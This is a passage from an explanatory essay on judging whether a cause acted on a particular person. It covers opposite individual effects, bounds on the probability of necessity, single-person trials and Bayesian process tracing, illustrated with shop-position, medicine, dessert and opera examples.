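| A few shift greatly | +5 for two, 0 for eight | +1 |
| People shift in opposite directions | +3 for six, −2 for four | +1 |

An experiment that shows the flat to some people at noon and others in the evening can find the same average effect whether light shifts everyone slightly, shifts a few people greatly, or shifts people in opposite directions. A tenant who says that light makes no difference to her is wrong in the first case and probably right in the second. In the third, some tenants can truthfully say that bright light put them off. The spread of ratings might help distinguish these cases, because light cannot have moved everyone equally if ratings are more spread out at noon than in the evening. Yes-or-no choices cannot be used this way.

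Opposite effects can also hide a strong influence almost completely. Nakajima and colleagues led people in a mock shop to use a particular hand. Right-hand users took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row and 8 per cent from the leftmost, while left-hand users took 7 per cent from the rightmost and 63 per cent from the leftmost. If half of all shoppers used each hand, about 35 per cent of items would come from each end. A researcher who compared the two ends would find almost no difference, although position strongly affected both groups.

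### Measuring effects person by person

Researchers can look for such differences by testing the same people repeatedly under both conditions. In *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, Bolger, Zee and colleagues did this with data from four experiments and argue that experimenters should expect effects to differ between people instead of treating the differences as error. Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, trace the distinction between individual and average effects to the psychologist Gordon Allport and the statistician Donald Rubin.

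Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, ask whether people differ only in the size of an effect or also in its direction. In an experiment they reanalysed, 58 people judged whether striped patterns leaned left or right. On average, the participants responded 85 milliseconds faster to patterns that leaned slightly right than to those that leaned slightly left. Six participants probably responded faster to the left-leaning patterns, though the evidence was strong for only one.

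Some apparent reversals are noise. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are usually slower when the word names a different colour. Nine of 121 people seemed to show the reverse, but Rouder and Haaf's analysis favoured the view that everyone had the usual effect. Response times vary so much that, even after 100 trials in each condition, the estimate of one person's effect is typically off by about 28 milliseconds, when the average effect is only about 50. Rouder and Haaf recommend at least 100 trials per person in each condition, but Schubert and colleagues reject any general rule and advise researchers to simulate their own design first.

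Real reversals are probably more common in preferences and beliefs. Rouder and Haaf describe research on the truth effect, in which most people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. A minority rate it as less likely, so repeating an advertising claim might persuade most customers but make a few doubt it.

### The probability of necessity

Many questions about preferences concern a single event, where a person was exposed to a possible cause and someone asks whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that a person who was exposed and had the outcome would not have had it without the exposure.

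In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) describe a medicine that trials show raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, and they ask whether she is healthy because of the medicine.

Suppose that, of 30 children like Ann, 10 would be healthy without the medicine and 20 with it. If the medicine harms nobody, the 20 include the 10 who would have been healthy anyway, and the other 10 are healthy because of it. The chance that it helped Ann, who took it and is healthy, is then 1 in 2. But the medicine might instead cure all 20 children who would have been ill and harm the 10 who would have been well. Then every healthy child who took it, including Ann, is healthy because of it. A trial of any size would give the same results in both cases.

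Tian and Pearl give the general limits. Let *p*₁ be the share of people with the outcome among those who have the factor, and *p*₀ the share among those who do not. If researchers assigned the factor at random, then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

The lower limit is 0 if its formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit is 1 if its formula gives more than 1. For Ann, the limits are 50 and 100 per cent. The lower limit is the exact answer only if the factor never prevents the outcome. The formula for the lower limit is also the one used to attribute 9 of every 12 cancers to smoking among people who smoked and drank. Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists rarely state the assumptions needed to treat this figure as a probability of causation.

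### How many denials were wrong

These limits also apply to the stocking experiment. Shoppers chose a pair 40 per cent of the time when it lay on the far right and 12 per cent when it lay on the far left, so at least (40 − 12) / 40 = 70 per cent of those who chose it on the right would not have chosen it on the left. In the word-pair experiment, learning the related pair raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent, so at least 50 per cent of the students who gave a target answer after learning the pair would not have given it otherwise. In both cases the upper limit is 100 per cent.

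These figures are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in Nisbett and Wilson or Tian and Pearl. Because only 52 shoppers took part, the true minimum could be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent.

If the percentages are right, at least 15 of the 21 or so shoppers who chose the rightmost pair were wrong to deny that position had influenced them. Because the pairs were identical, shoppers unaffected by position would have spread their choices evenly over the four places. Only 12 per cent of the whole group chose the leftmost pair, so at most 4 × 12 = 48 per cent can have been unaffected. At least about half of all the denials were therefore wrong, and all of them may have been. This estimate is as rough as the other, but it is the closest the experiment comes to judging individual shoppers.

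The same reasoning applies to Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratios, whose denominator is the number of students a cue probably influenced. They estimated that number by subtracting the target answers expected without the cue from those given with it, but this difference is only a minimum. If some students noticed the link with "ocean" and "moon" and avoided saying "Tide" for that reason, the cue must have led more of the others to say it, and the true awareness ratios were lower than the published ones.

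### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that the two problems in their title need different methods. They illustrate this with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court accepted that the drug might cause diabetes at the highest dose, but found no proof that it had done so in the cases it examined, and Pfizer won.

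Courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above 50 per cent. But the formula gives only a minimum, so this probability can be above 50 per cent even when the risk has less than doubled. A company would make the same mistake if it rejected a customer's explanation because the advertisement she cited had raised sales by only half. The probability of necessity would be at least 33 per cent and could be much higher.

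Dawid and Musio think that someone deciding whether to take a drug needs forecasts of her risk with the drug and without it, but not counterfactuals. A woman who asks whether the drug caused her diabetes is asking about a world in which she did not take it. Nobody can observe that world, so people have to decide what it would have been like. In one of Dawid and Musio's examples, American states sued tobacco companies for the health costs caused by concealing the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, people might have lived longer and cost the health services more. To claim damages, the states had to imagine people who were healthier but died at the same age. Dawid and Musio say that such choices are a matter of imagination rather than science.

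The stocking figures also depend on which positions are compared. The minimum of 70 per cent compares the far right with the far left. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair 40 per cent of the time and the pair next to it 31 per cent of the time, so the minimum for moving a pair one place to the left is only (40 − 31) / 40, or 22.5 per cent. Some shoppers may also have picked a pair on a whim, and the answer for them depends on whether we assume they would have had the same whim if the pairs had been in a different order. A shopper who denies that position affected the choice can therefore be wrong for one comparison and right for another.

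The limits also assume that the person resembles the people in the data, and knowing more about her can narrow the range. Suppose that nine in ten shoppers use their right hand and behave like the people in Nakajima's mock shop. About 57 per cent of items would then come from the rightmost row and 14 per cent from the leftmost, so the minimum for someone who took an item from the right is 76 per cent. If she is known to have used her right hand, the minimum rises to (62 − 8) / 62, or 87 per cent. If she took the item from the right with her left hand, the limits are 0 and 100 per cent, so the data do not help.

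Grouping people by their measured traits does not always narrow the range of possible estimates much. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients that estimated the chance that a factor was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Grouping the patients this way lowered the upper limit on that chance from 23.7 to 16.8 per cent but left the lower limit at zero.

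### Trials on one person

The closest match for Ben is Ben himself on another day. In a single-person, or N-of-1, trial, a researcher switches one person between conditions in random order and records the response each time. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* traces the name to researchers at McMaster University in the 1980s, but describes a much older example in which Cushny and Peebles gave patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo three possible sleeping drugs on different nights, with untreated nights in between.

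Suppose Ben wants to know whether background music makes him order dessert. Over 20 evenings at the same restaurant, a computer chooses ten at random for music. In these invented results, he orders dessert on nine of the ten evenings with music and three of the ten without. If music had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in favour of music about one time in a hundred. This is good evidence that music makes Ben more likely to order dessert, even if it has no effect on the average diner.

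Psychologists often use a similar design in the laboratory. In the experiment with tilted patterns, every participant judged both kinds of pattern many times, so Rouder and Haaf could identify individuals who probably differed from the majority. Outside the laboratory, such trials are better known in medicine. In *N-of-1 randomized trials for psychological and health behavior outcomes* (2015), Shaffer, Falzon and colleagues recommended them when people respond differently to the same treatment, but wrote that nobody knew how much researchers had used them to study behaviour.

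As with Holland's lamp, the effect has to wear off before the next switch, and the person has to be otherwise stable. If Ben acquires a taste for the restaurant's cheesecake on a musical evening, he may order it on silent ones too. *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* recommends washout periods, gaps long enough for one condition's effect to fade before the next begins. In simulations, *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* found that lingering effects made false positives more likely, especially in single-person trials. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that a trend or a regular cycle can also mislead. For example, Ben might order more desserts at weekends, and most of the musical evenings might happen to fall then.

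Medical trials often hide which treatment a patient is receiving, but Ben can hear whether music is playing. If he believes music makes him indulgent, he may order dessert because of that belief. The trial would then correctly show that music affects him, but it would not show why.

The trial also can't establish whether music caused Ben to order dessert on a particular evening. According to *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology*, psychological causes produce their effects only with some probability, because many other processes influence behaviour at the same time. Ben sometimes orders dessert without music. If he orders it on an evening with music, the chance that he would otherwise have gone without is at least (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 67 per cent. This is the same formula as for the shoppers, but it uses Ben's own behaviour, so it doesn't depend on assuming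 that he resembles other people.

### Tastes that took years to form

Clara loves opera, and her father played opera records throughout her childhood. No trial can show whether the records caused her taste, because nobody can repeat her childhood without them. A washout period would have to remove the taste itself, which is the lasting effect the researcher wants to explain. Researchers could test what sustains her enjoyment now, for example by varying whether she listens alone or with friends, but that would not show how it began.

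They can instead use process tracing, which means checking a single case for the traces each explanation predicts. Suppose the alternative explanation is that Clara's husband introduced her to opera in her twenties, and a researcher initially considers the two equally likely. The researcher then looks for two traces. The chances in this table are invented.

| Trace | Chance of finding it if the records were the cause | Chance if the husband was | Probability of the records if she finds it | Probability if she does not |
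|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage diary entry about loving an opera | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Childhood photographs showing opera records at home | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

The last two columns come from Bayes's theorem. Since the explanations start out equally likely, the probability after finding the diary entry is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls evidence like the diary entry a smoking gun, because it is unlikely to turn up but strongly supports an explanation if it does. The photographs are a hoop test, which an explanation has to pass to remain plausible. Finding them supports the explanation only moderately, but their absence would almost rule out the records as the explanation.

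Process tracing can help when Clara's own account cannot, because a diary from the time does not depend on what she now believes about her taste. But the researcher has to estimate the chances in the table herself, and another researcher who thinks most teenagers never write about music would choose different ones. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is right, but both may be, since the records may have made Clara receptive and her husband may have bought the tickets.

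The diary could show that Clara loved opera before she met her husband, but not that she would have disliked or ignored it without the records, since a musical child might have discovered opera at school. Evidence about how something happened is therefore only partial evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

Dawid and colleagues calculate how much the intermediate steps can reveal about whether Ann's medicine helped her. If researchers know the average effect at each step of a long chain of similar steps, finding that every step occurred in her case raises the minimum probability that the medicine helped her only from 50 to 58 per cent. In a more favourable case, a prescription is the only way to get the medicine, and the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise be ill. Evidence that Ann took it then fixes the probability that the prescription helped her at exactly two thirds,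 because a third of children would have been healthy anyway. A missing step can be more decisive, because the probability is zero if the medicine works only when swallowed and Ann did not swallow it. In such chains, the steps can therefore serve as hoop tests but not as smoking guns.

Dawid and colleagues also work out which step is most worth checking. They imagine a row of 121 dominoes, in which each fall raises the chance that the next domino falls from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent. Someone knocked over the first domino, and the last is down. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46.1 per cent. Finding the second domino down raises this minimum only to 46.3 per cent, because it was almost certain to have fallen. Finding the middle one down raises it to 50.1 per cent. If either is still standing, the minimum drops to zero. Likewise, evidence that Clara was interested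 at 14 would be more useful than evidence that she heard the first record her father bought.

The researcher may also be unsure whether the supposed cause occurred. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) recommends multiplying the probability of causation by the probability of exposure, given that the outcome occurred. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Clara heard the records, and a 60 per cent chance that they were necessary if she did, the probability that she heard them and they were necessary is 48 per cent.

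Dawid and colleagues conclude that researchers usually learn more from knowing when a cause works than from following its intermediate steps. For example, studies of many families might find that records in the home create a love of opera mainly in children who already sing. Knowing whether Clara sang as a child could then be more useful than another diary entry for judging whether records led to her love of opera.
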